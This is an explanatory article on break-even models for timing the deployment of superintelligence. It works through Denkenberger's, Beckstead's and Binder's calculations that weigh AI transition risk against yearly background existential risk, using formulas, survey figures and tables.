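# Break-even models of AI delay and background existential risk

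## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Break-even models of AI delay are small mathematical models of when to build superintelligence, which is what most writers in this debate call AI far more capable than people at almost every task. Building it soon risks a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Waiting gives researchers time to make that disaster less likely, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. The models express both risks as probabilities and are used to find the break-even point, where waiting a little longer adds as much risk as it takes away.

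In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the choice to one facing a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it works, the patient gains many more years in better health. A more skilful surgeon may also become available if the patient waits. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use, because a heart patient who refuses surgery is still in danger, unlike someone who refuses to play roulette.

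Three quantities define the problem. The transition risk, *r*, is the one-off probability that the arrival of advanced AI ends in existential catastrophe. The background hazard, *b*, is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from all other causes. The safety progress rate, *k*, is the fraction of the remaining transition risk that one more year of preparation removes. Whoever controls the launch can launch now and face the current *r*, or wait, face *b* each year, and then launch with a lower *r*.

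Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counted both world wars, smallpox and AIDS as "mere ripples" on this scale, since none of them determined the long-term fate of the species. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would belong in *b* only if humanity never recovered. A catastrophe can also be existential without killing everyone, if it leaves the survivors permanently unable to rebuild.

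### State risk and step risk

The models build on the distinction between state risks and step risks that Bostrom drew in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines a state risk as one that comes with being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. The usual example is an asteroid strike. Unless somebody can deflect it, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can happen.

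A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Launching an advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example, and a century without a launch carries none of this risk. The philosopher Toby Ord called this transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020), and Binder (2021) adopted the term in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder also points out that the same structure applies beyond AI. A geoengineering project, for example, might permanently lower the danger from climate change but cause its own catastrophe if the engineers botch it.

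With a state risk, there is always some reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. With a step risk, the best timing depends on whether delay makes the step safer or more dangerous. Advanced AI is a hard case because it is a step risk that, if all goes well, ends many state risks. Sandberg (2017) argues in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that a risky transition that lowers state risk should come earlier, as long as moving it forward does not make the transition itself more dangerous. If the transition does not lower state risk, humanity may want to put it off indefinitely. Almost all of the disagreement about delaying AI is over whether AI would lower state risk and whether developing it sooner would make the transition more dangerous.

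### From a century's risk to a yearly hazard

People who estimate existential risk often give a figure for a whole century, but a timing model needs one for a year. To convert between them, we use the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, anyone alive in the five-hundredth year faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe that year. The chance as seen from today that the catastrophe falls in that year is only about 0.06%, because it may well have happened earlier.

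To get from a year to a century, cut the time into many short slices. The chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one, and as the slices shrink the product over *t* years approaches e^(−*bt*). The probability of catastrophe within a century is therefore *P* = 1 − e^(−100*b*). Solving for *b* gives

*b* = −ln(1 − *P*) / 100

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nothing here is special to the end of the world. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of blood-clot prevention after joint replacement, uses the same formula to turn the two-year probabilities of complications into yearly ones.

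Simply dividing by 100 is good enough for small risks and goes wrong for large ones:

| Risk over a century | Divided by 100 | Yearly hazard *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.100% | 0.105% |
| 20% | 0.200% | 0.223% |
| 50% | 0.500% | 0.693% |
| 90% | 0.900% | 2.303% |

A hazard of 0.5% a year for a century produces a total risk of about 39%, less than the 50% found by multiplying 0.5% by 100.

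The formula assumes that the hazard stays constant, and a single figure for the century cannot show whether it does. If a 10% risk fell entirely within the first twenty years, the annual hazard during those years would be about 0.53%, five times the figure in the table, and waiting now would be much more dangerous. Sandberg worked through several shapes of survival curve and concluded that nobody knows enough to draw up a sensible mortality table for humanity.

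There is good evidence, though, about one part of *b*, the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the exponential formula to infer a limit on this risk from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction hazard had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as almost impossible. They think the true rate is likely below 1 in 87,000 a year. They also checked for bias arising from the fact that only survivors can examine the record, and found that under most plausible models, correcting for it changes the bound by less than a factor of two.

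At 1 in 87,000 a year, waiting a decade adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk. (A percentage point is an absolute change in a probability, so a fall from 10% to 9% is one point.) The asteroid illustrates state risk clearly but gives very little reason to hurry. The case for speed therefore depends on the human-made part of *b*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no bound on that part, because a long history without nuclear or biological weapons is no evidence about a world that has them.

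### A ten-year delay, worked through

The simplest published version of the trade-off is a calculation in one forum comment. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, August 2025) asked EA Forum readers to place themselves on a scale from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building it. In the comments, Michael Dickens wrote that it was very unclear whether building AI would raise or lower the other existential risks, and Denkenberger replied with the calculation.

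Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI is 10% if it arrives now. Suppose also that someone wants superintelligence eventually, or thinks it inevitable, and cares only about minimizing total existential risk. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of background risk, so the delay makes sense only if it can bring the AI risk below 9%. Denkenberger offered both numbers as suppositions, and the calculation is useful mainly as a way to compare the two risks.

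The exact threshold is slightly kinder to delay. If the launch happens now, humanity comes through with a probability of 90%. If it happens in ten years, humanity has to survive the decade first, which at 0.1% a year has a probability of e^(−0.01), or 99.005%. The survivors must then still pass the transition. The two options are equal when

0.99005 × (1 − *r*) = 0.90

which gives *r* = 9.1%. Adding the decade's 1% to a later 9% counts some catastrophes twice, because a world that a pandemic has already destroyed cannot be destroyed again by AI. With *r* at exactly 9% after ten years, the total risk of waiting is 9.9%, and waiting has already won by a tenth of a percentage point.

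The correction is tiny here but grows with the risk of launching AI. If *r* started at 50%, the same ten-year delay would break even by lowering it only half a percentage point, to 49.5%. This is because a background catastrophe deprives humanity of its future only in cases where the AI would have turned out well, which at 50% is half of them. So the more dangerous AI is today, the smaller the absolute reduction in risk needed to justify a given delay.

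A fall in transition risk from 10% to 9.1% over ten years means that preparation removes a little under 1% of the remaining risk each year. That rate seems modest for a research field, but the calculation doesn't show whether safety research achieves it, which is an empirical question.

The comparison also covers only two dates, now and ten years from now. If *r* falls from 10% to 8.5% in the first two years and then stops falling, waiting the full ten years gives a total risk of 9.4%, which is lower than the risk of launching today. But waiting only two years gives 8.7%, because the other eight years add background risk without reducing *r*. Finding the best date requires weighing the benefit of each further moment of delay against its harm, as Binder's model does.

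### What the sum takes for granted

Four assumptions hold this calculation up, and much of the later argument about delay is really an argument about one or another of them.

One assumption is that a successful AI ends the background risk. Denkenberger expects nuclear and pandemic risks to rise in the build-up to superintelligence and thinks that afterwards they "would likely be solved". Bostrom's 2026 paper describes how an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably acts on good human intentions, could help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Dickens guessed that AI in the form of widely available tools would make existential risk worse, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build, while an AI strong enough to govern the world would lower it if it did not kill everyone.

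This affects the result because a delay does harm by prolonging exposure to the hazard that AI would have removed. If a successful AI removed only half of the 0.1% background risk, the break-even in the ten-year example would rise from 9.1% to about 9.5%, and a much smaller improvement in safety would justify the wait. If it removed none, any improvement in safety would justify the wait.

The sum also treats any AI failure as total and permanent, with no partial failures or second attempts after a near miss. It counts all successes the same. Binder acknowledges in a footnote that this ignores the possibility that some good futures might be much better than others, and sets aside outcomes worse than extinction, such as futures full of suffering. A decade of delay that led to a wiser or fairer use of AI, with the same chance of survival, would add no value in such a model. The word "launch"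 is a simplification too. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments with no single moment of decision, though he expects the main considerations to still apply.

The calculation also assumes that the delay is real and temporary. If one country stops developing AI and another carries on, the delay may reduce risk by less than assumed. Denkenberger worried that a pause might become permanent, that lifting it might add risk, and that the world might get only one chance to pause and use it at the wrong time.

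Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent noticeably lowers the break-even. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a ten-year pause never ends, and that never building advanced AI would permanently forfeit most of humanity's potential. The break-even then drops from 9.1% to 8.2%, about the same reduction as that caused by the whole decade of nuclear, biological and other background risk. People who think humanity could flourish without superintelligence will reject the second assumption, and for them most of the reduction from 9.1% disappears.

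### Why the postponed benefits drop out

The remaining assumption, and the strangest to a newcomer, is that only survival counts. Ten years without superintelligence might mean ten years without its medicines and wealth, but Denkenberger's sum leaves these out. The justification goes back to an essay that at first looks like an argument for haste.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating what humanity loses by delaying settlement of the rest of the universe. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, the region could hold 10^23 people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom's figure rises to about 10^29 a second if the minds are simulated rather than biological. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being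 as possible, would therefore seem to have no more urgent task than speeding up technology.

Bostrom draws the opposite lesson, because the same vast numbers apply to the risk of never reaching a good future. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. One percent of even a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom argues that utilitarians can therefore summarize their whole programme as "Minimize existential risk!" Ord makes a related point in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023), that an action's expected value can scale with everything humanity might ever achieve, even if the danger it addresses is only a few years away.

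On these terms, a ten-year delay postpones benefits equivalent to only a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk, because ten years is so small a share of a billion. Including them would leave the 9.1% unchanged to five decimal places. Even that loss depends on what eventually ends humanity. Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that if faster progress also brings humanity's end forward, then speeding up just skips a good early year of history.

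However, the argument depends heavily on counting future lives as much as present ones. With a constant discount rate of 0.1% a year, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay, rather than Bostrom's ten million. At 1% a year, it is worth about one year. In the break-even calculation, discounting the value of the future has exactly the same effect as adding background hazard, so a 0.1% rate would double the loss from waiting in Denkenberger's example. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly think it wrong to discount moral goods for time alone. He says his estimate of the loss could still hold with some discounting, but the claim that safety is worth millions of years of delay would not hold with much.

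In 2003, Bostrom also made an exception for the person-affecting view, which in this debate counts only the interests of people who already exist. Some of those people would die during a delay. Most later timing models took the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, so they weighed the risk of AI only against other existential risks.

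## Beckstead's 2015 model: how much extra AI risk cancels a year gained

Denkenberger assumed his two numbers. Ten years earlier, Nick Beckstead had made much the same comparison using numbers from a survey. He calculated how much extra danger from AI would cancel the benefit of getting it sooner, rather than how much safety a delay must provide.

Beckstead worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making group then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell and now called Coefficient Giving. The group was planning to fund scientific research and wanted to know whether faster progress in some fields would make a global catastrophe more likely. It used Bostrom's term for this topic, differential technological development. AI was the first field it examined. In *Differential Technological Development*, posted on GiveWell's blog on 30 September 2015, Beckstead (2015) examined a claim he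 sometimes heard, that speeding up AI would be harmful.

### The Oxford survey

Beckstead took his numbers from a conference on global catastrophic risk held in July 2008 by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where he later worked. An informal survey went round the participants, asking for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers for human extinction:

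| Cause of extinction before 2100 | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |
| Any cause | 19% |

Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom.

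Beckstead subtracted AI's 5% from the total of 19% and treated the other 14 percentage points as the background risk. This figure is rough. The other causes in the table add up to only 12.6 points, or 11.6 if "all wars" already includes the nuclear ones. Some of the gap may come from dangers missing from the list, since respondents wrote in several, including totalitarian world government and asteroid strikes. But medians don't have to add up, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, warn that a figure calculated from a group's medians can differ substantially from the group's median answer to the combined question.

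### From 14 points to 3.29%

Beckstead spread the 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100. He assumed that AI, if developed safely, would make the other risks negligible for the rest of the century, and he counted only extinction. Each year of exposure then carries

14 / 85 = 0.165 percentage points

of background risk. If AI arrives a year sooner, humanity avoids that 0.165 points. The gain disappears if the rush raises the risk from AI by the same amount, from 5% to 5.165%. As a fraction of the original 5%, that is an increase of 3.29%. Longer speed-ups are simple multiples:

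| AI arrives sooner by | Other risk avoided | Relative rise in AI risk that cancels it | AI risk at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 points | 3.29% | 5.16% |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 16.47% | 5.82% |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 32.94% | 6.65% |

In Denkenberger's example, preparation had to remove a little under 1% of the remaining AI risk each year to justify waiting. In Beckstead's model, it has to remove more than three times that share, because his figure for background risk is about 1.65 times as large and his figure for AI risk is half as large.

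Using the survey's numbers in this calculation creates two problems. The smaller is that respondents made their guesses in 2008, so some of their 14 percentage points covered seven years that had already passed safely by 2015. Spreading the points over 92 years instead of 85 lowers the one-year figure from 3.29% to 3.04%.

The larger problem is that the calculation treats AI as certain to arrive before 2100, while the survey had no question about how likely that was. If respondents thought the chance was 50%, their 5% estimate implied a transition risk *r* of 10%. Speeding AI up would then spare humanity a year of other dangers only in the half of cases where AI arrives. The break-even rise in AI risk would also halve, to about 1.65%.

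### Only the ratio matters

Beckstead had little confidence in the conference's estimates, so he added a table for readers with other views. It depends on a single quantity, the risk from AI divided by all other risk, which we can call *R*. The rise in AI risk that cancels a speed-up is

years gained / (85 × *R*)

On the survey's numbers, *R* is 5/14, or about 0.36. Beckstead gave the results for values from 0.1 to 10:

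| AI arrives sooner by | *R* = 0.1 | *R* = 0.3 | *R* = 1 | *R* = 3 | *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.76% | 3.92% | 1.18% | 0.39% | 0.12% |
| 5 years | 58.82% | 19.61% | 5.88% | 1.96% | 0.59% |
| 10 years | 117.65% | 39.22% | 11.76% | 3.92% | 1.18% |

For someone who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous as everything else combined, getting it ten years sooner would be worthwhile even if that doubled the risk from AI. For someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, raising AI risk by about 0.1% of its level cancels the benefit of getting AI a year sooner. Brian Tomasik, commenting on GiveWell's blog, put the ratio of AI risk to other risk close to 10 and concluded that the model still implied AI should not be sped up.

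The overall level of risk cancels out of the formula. If the conference overestimated every risk, including AI, by a factor of three, the break-even figures stay the same. Later forecasts were much lower. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions) put it at 1%. These lower estimates change the break-even only if AI's share of the total risk also changes.

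### Twenty years to halve the risk

The tables give the rise in AI risk that would cancel a speed-up, but not the rise that a speed-up would cause. Beckstead left that out because he couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to model it. In an example he gave instead, 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research would then remove an average of 0.125 points of AI risk, while each year of waiting would add 0.165 points of other risk. On these numbers, each year of speed-up would lower total risk by an average of 0.04 points.

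The margin is thin, and a modest change to any one input reverses the answer:

| Input | Value in the example | Delay lowers total risk if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed to halve AI risk | 20 years | under 15.2 years |
| Risk from AI | 5% | over 6.6% |
| All other risk by 2100 | 14 points | under 10.6 points |
| Share of other risk that a safe AI ends | 100% | under 76% |
| Chance that AI arrives by 2100, with its overall risk still at 5% | 100% | under 76% |

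Some of these changes are easy to believe. Nanotechnology weapons and accidents together account for 5.5 points in the survey. Anyone who rejects the respondents' nanotechnology estimates entirely is left with 8.5 points of other risk, or 0.1 points a year, which makes delay the better option.

The belief that 20 years of research would halve the risk can also favor either speed or delay, depending on when in those 20 years the progress comes. Beckstead divided the 2.5 points evenly over the 20 years, and noted that the picture gets "substantially more complicated" otherwise. A natural alternative is that research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, which is what the safety progress rate *k* measures. Halving the risk in 20 years requires a *k* of about 3.4%. An AI that arrived a year sooner would then be 3.5% more dangerous, and one that arrived ten years sooner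 would be 41% more dangerous. Both increases exceed their break-evens, 3.29% and 33%, and so favor delay.

Delay reduces total risk only slightly in this version. The first extra year removes 0.170 points of AI risk and adds 0.165 points of other risk. By the second year, the two amounts are almost exactly equal.

### An unclear sign

Beckstead concluded that the net effect of faster AI progress on total risk "seems unclear". This challenged the view that speeding up AI research would clearly make extinction more likely, because on the survey's numbers, faster progress could easily make it less likely. But he listed many reasons not to rely on the result.

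Risks other than AI are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. Beckstead thought the dangers from future technologies were small in 2015, would probably peak later, and might then decline as defences improved. The order in which technologies arrive could therefore matter more than the average yearly risk. If AI is due in 2050 and advanced nanotechnology in 2060, getting AI sooner would not reduce the danger from nanotechnology, because a safe AI would already be there to deal with it. If nanotechnology is due just before AI, getting AI slightly sooner could avoid most of that danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell later built a model in which the background hazard changes with technology.

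The returns to preparation are just as uncertain. Early work might matter most, or safety research might become more effective once AI development is further along. Beckstead also thought AI might be so far off, and extra preparation worth so little by then, that losing a year would make no noticeable difference. The survey's 5% must already reflect respondents' guesses about when AI would arrive and how well prepared the world would be, but nobody knows what those guesses were.

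A safe AI also might not end the other risks. Beckstead thought biological weapons might become much less dangerous, but that nuclear and other advanced weapons could still do enormous damage.

He also left out some effects of speed unrelated to years of exposure. A faster pace could change which country or company gets advanced AI first, and how much computing power is available when it does. He described the world of 2015 as relatively stable and peaceful, and thought developers in such a world were especially likely to put safety first. This is an argument for building AI before those conditions end, and it is weaker if they already have.

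### Why the survey's numbers are out of date

Beckstead guessed that the survey, taken at a conference on global catastrophes, had selected for people who were unusually worried about them. Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the results, although some may have meant zero, and advised readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt". Beard and colleagues add that people surveyed at a conference may influence one another, so their answers may not be independent.

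High concern alone would barely change the break-even if it inflated every risk equally. The balance between the risks has aged worse. In 2008 the median respondent rated nanotechnology weapons as dangerous as superintelligent AI. *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Reason's dispatch from the conference, reports that Bostrom's opening talk named nuclear war, biotech plagues and nanotechnology arms races among the biggest risks. The dispatch doesn't mention AI.

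Opinion about AI has moved since then, though how much depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median was 5%, the same as at the conference, but their mean was 16.2%. Replacing Beckstead's 5% with 16.2%, while keeping his 14 points of other risk, lowers the break-even for one year from 3.29% to about 1%. Unlike the earlier question, the newer one had no 2100 deadline and included outcomes short of extinction.

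More recent forecasts put AI well ahead of the other dangers, at least if it advances quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI, which makes *R* about 2. With 74 years left until 2100, a rise in AI risk of about 0.7% would then cancel a year gained. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30% and the break-even rise is 3.2%, almost the same as Beckstead's. Most of these catastrophes would leave survivors, so AI's share of extinction risk could be quite different. Ord's 2020 estimates, which cover existential catastrophe, also put AI above all other causes combined.

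The same experts gave some evidence on how much faster progress raises AI risk, which Beckstead could not model. Their median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. This fivefold rise is larger than any break-even figure in Beckstead's tables, but it can't be attributed to speed alone, because the two scenarios also differ in what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

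## Binder's 2021 model: the best date to deploy

Damon Binder's 2021 model includes how fast safety research lowers the danger of launching a superintelligence. Beckstead's tables leave this out, so they cannot be used to identify the best year to launch. Binder supposes that humanity can build a superintelligence whenever it likes. As in Denkenberger's calculation, the launch either goes well or ends in catastrophe, and the only goal is to maximize the chance that it goes well.

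Binder also assumes that any attempt to build the system succeeds, but argues that this assumption matters less than it seems. If little is lost when an attempt fails, the chance of failure doesn't change whether it is worth trying now.

To reach the good outcome with a launch at date *T*, humanity has to survive until *T* and then launch safely. With a constant background hazard, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−*bT*), so the overall chance of success is

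*P*(*T*) = (1 − *r*(*T*)) × e^(−*bT*)

where *r*(*T*) is the transition risk of a launch on that date. While safety research makes progress, waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. At the best date the two effects cancel, which means that the slope of *P* is zero. By the product rule, the slope is

e^(−*bT*) × [−*r*′(*T*) − *b*(1 − *r*(*T*))]

Here *r*′(*T*) is the yearly change in transition risk, a negative number as long as AI is getting safer. The factor in front is never zero, so the bracket has to be, and that gives

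−*r*′(*T*) / (1 − *r*(*T*)) = *b*

The left side is the proportional growth in the chance of a safe launch. If that chance goes from 90% to 91% in a year, it has grown by about 1.1%. So humanity should wait while this growth rate exceeds *b*, and launch when it no longer does.

Waiting is right whenever transition risk falls by more percentage points a year than *b* adds, however dangerous AI is. This is because the chance of a safe launch is never more than 100%, so its proportional growth is never smaller than its growth in percentage points. If *b* is 0.1%, a fall of more than 0.1 percentage points a year is enough.

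The condition compares only neighbouring dates, and Binder warns in a footnote that a better date may lie further off. Suppose *r* stays at 10% for five years while researchers lay the groundwork, then drops to 5%. Waiting one year does not lower *r*. An immediate launch succeeds 90% of the time, and waiting the full five years raises that to 94.5%.

### The risk at which to launch

To get numbers out of the model, Binder assumes that transition risk falls exponentially from its present level *r*₀, so that *r*(*t*) = *r*₀e^(−*kt*). At any moment it is then falling at a rate of *kr*. Putting this into the condition gives *kr* = *b*(1 − *r*), and solving for *r* gives the launch threshold:

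*r*\* = *b* / (*b* + *k*)

Above this level of risk humanity should wait, and below it humanity should launch. The starting risk *r*₀ doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who thinks AI is 50% likely to end in catastrophe today and someone who says 10% should launch at the same threshold, if they agree about *b* and *k*. The more worried person just has longer to wait. The best wait is the time *r* takes to fall from *r*₀ to the threshold:

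*T*\* = ln(*r*₀ / *r*\*) / *k*

If *r*₀ is already below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

The same condition, solved for *k* instead, gives the slowest safety progress that justifies waiting at the current level of risk:

*k*\* = *b*(1 − *r*) / *r*

A reader might easily take the model to mean that humanity should launch once *k* has dropped to *b*. That is right only when *r* is 50%. The two rates are fractions of different things: *k* removes a share of the chance of failure, while *b* removes a share of the chance of success. With a *b* of 0.1%, the break-even rate varies enormously:

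| Transition risk now | Break-even progress rate *k*\* |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% a year |
| 5% | 1.9% a year |
| 10% | 0.9% a year |
| 50% | 0.1% a year |
| 90% | 0.01% a year |

When the risk from AI is high, delay is worthwhile even if research reduces that risk by only a small fraction each year. Once the risk falls to 1%, research has to cut the remaining risk by almost a tenth each year to justify more delay.

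### Twenty-three years

Binder's illustration uses a *b* of 0.1% a year, the same figure Denkenberger later supposed, and a *k* of 10% a year. The threshold is then 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. If the risk today is 10%, the best wait is about 23 years, which raises humanity's overall chance from 90% to 96.7%.

| Launch after | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving until launch | Overall chance of success |
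|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 5 years | 6.1% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 23 years | 1.0% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| 50 years | 0.07% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 100 years | under 0.001% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

(Strictly, *k* here is a continuous rate, and 10% removes about 9.5% of the risk over a full year. If research removes exactly 10% each year, the best wait is 22.4 years.)

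The first ten years of delay produce about four-fifths of the gain, and after that the curve is fairly flat. Launching ten years before the best date reduces the gain by about 0.7 percentage points, while launching ten years after it reduces the gain by about half as much. Even waiting a century is slightly better than launching today.

These figures depend heavily on *k*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research buys, so the 10% is no more than an illustration. Keeping *b* at 0.1% and today's risk at 10%, other values give:

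| Progress rate *k* | Launch threshold | Best wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16.7% | none | 90.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 9.5 years | 90.05% |
| 2.5% | 3.8% | 38 years | 92.5% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 11 years | 98.5% |

Faster research always lowers the threshold and improves the odds, but it can make the best wait longer or shorter. Very slow research isn't worth waiting for and very fast research is soon finished, so the best wait is longest, at about 38 years, when *k* is around 2.5%.

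At 1%, the best wait is nearly a decade, but it improves on an immediate launch by only 0.05 percentage points. If research removes a constant fraction of the risk each year in Beckstead's example, Binder's formula gives a best wait of a little under three years and a gain of about 0.02 points. The choice between launching now and launching in ten years may therefore matter very little if safety research is slow, but a great deal if it is fast.

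### Why the model always ends in a launch

If *b* stays constant, however small it is, humanity is certain to go extinct eventually without superintelligence. At 0.1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten thousand. Binder concludes that as long as the background risk never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually launch no matter how dangerous the AI is, because any chance of success is better than certain extinction.

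Binder also derives a limit on how long the best wait can be. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − *r*₀, and the best date must do at least as well. Its chance of success can't exceed the chance of surviving until then, which is e^(−*bT*). So the best wait is never longer than −ln(1 − *r*₀) / *b*. With a *b* of 0.1%, this limit is 105 years if the risk of launching now is 10%, 693 years if it is 50%, and about 4,600 years if it is 99%.

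The limit holds however *r* changes, even if it stops falling. Suppose research can bring the risk down from 10% towards 5% but never below, and closes 10% of the remaining gap each year. The best wait shortens from 23 years to 17, and humanity launches at a risk of 5.9%, six times the earlier threshold. If the risk is stuck at 90%, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, with a 10% chance of success. Waiting a century would only lower that chance to 9%. In Gan's model too, if research achieves nothing, a pause only adds exposure, though the exposure there is to AI systems already in use.

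The model recommends launching at once if safety research is hopeless, which seems perverse. This recommendation depends on *b* staying above some positive level forever unless AI removes it. If arms control, better defences against pandemics and other measures instead lower *b* by 1% of its remaining level each year, the total background hazard over all future years is 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1, and humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving forever without AI. Never launching is then far better than launching with a transition risk stuck at 90%, and still half a percentage point better than launching with one stuck at 10%, provided that humanity can achieve its potential without superintelligence.

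Some background hazard would remain even then, because treaties can't prevent asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the likely upper limit on natural extinction risk at 1 in 87,000 a year. If only that risk were left, and it were no higher than this limit, humanity would last at least 87,000 years on average. Those years have no value in Binder's model, which includes only the chance of eventual success. Someone would very likely also learn to build a safer AI in that time.

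Lowering *b* helps even if humanity eventually deploys AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, recommends work on every source of existential risk alongside AI safety, and Binder's formulas support this. The overall chance of success depends on *b* and *k* only through their ratio, so halving the background hazard raises it exactly as much as doubling the speed of safety research. With Binder's numbers, either change raises the chance from 96.7% to 98.0%. The two changes differ only in the best wait, which is 30 years with a halved *b* and 15 years with a doubled *k*.

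### Launchers who fear for themselves

So far *b* has been the hazard to humanity as a whole. Binder thinks most of those who might launch an AI care more about the survival of themselves, their descendants or their ideals. Many disasters could destroy a government without ending humanity, so a government that cares more about its own survival uses a higher *b*.

Binder's example is a government threatened by nuclear war. If it estimates the yearly risk to itself at 1%, and *k* is still 10%, its launch threshold is 9.1% rather than 1%. If the risk from AI is 10% today, this government launches after about one year instead of 23, which lowers humanity's chance of success from 96.7% to 90.8%. Individuals have a similar reason to hurry because they face death from ordinary causes, and Bostrom (2026) finds that high catastrophe risks are often worth accepting for people now alive.

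Binder concludes from this that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk if it brings *r* below the level at which a selfish actor is willing to launch, but not below the level that humanity should accept. Economists call this risk compensation, which means that people use something more dangerously when it becomes safer.

Compensation can cancel nearly all the benefit of a technique without making matters worse. Suppose the risk is 20% today and the government above is the only one able to launch. It waits almost eight years, until the risk falls to 9.1%. If researchers publish a technique that halves today's risk to 10%, it waits only one year, and the AI it launches is exactly as dangerous as before. Humanity still comes out slightly ahead, because it spends seven fewer years exposed to background hazards.

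The technique does net harm only if the launch it brings forward replaces a safer one. This could happen if a treaty will transfer the decision in five years from the government to an international body that follows humanity's threshold of 1%. Without the technique, the risk is still 12% when the treaty takes effect, so the government never launches (assuming it doesn't rush to beat the treaty). The international body launches after 30 years, and humanity's chance of success is 96.1%. With the technique, the government launches within a year, and the chance is 90.8%.

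### Problems the decision-makers cannot see

A technique can backfire even if the launcher isn't selfish. Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, divides safety problems into those that company leaders and policymakers can recognise and those they are likely to overlook. Leaders probably won't deploy an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem therefore brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the problems they don't understand.

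Suppose, in Binder's model, that AI carries a 10% risk that leaders can see and a separate 10% risk that they can't, and that research cuts each by a tenth every year. The leaders launch after 23 years if they apply humanity's own threshold to the visible risk. By then each risk is about 1%, and the overall chance of success is 95.8%. A technique that halves the visible risk today brings the launch forward to year 16, when the hidden risk is still 2%, and the chance of success falls to 95.5%. If the technique eliminates the visible risk, the leaders launch at once, while the hidden risk is still 10%, and the chance of success falls to 90%.

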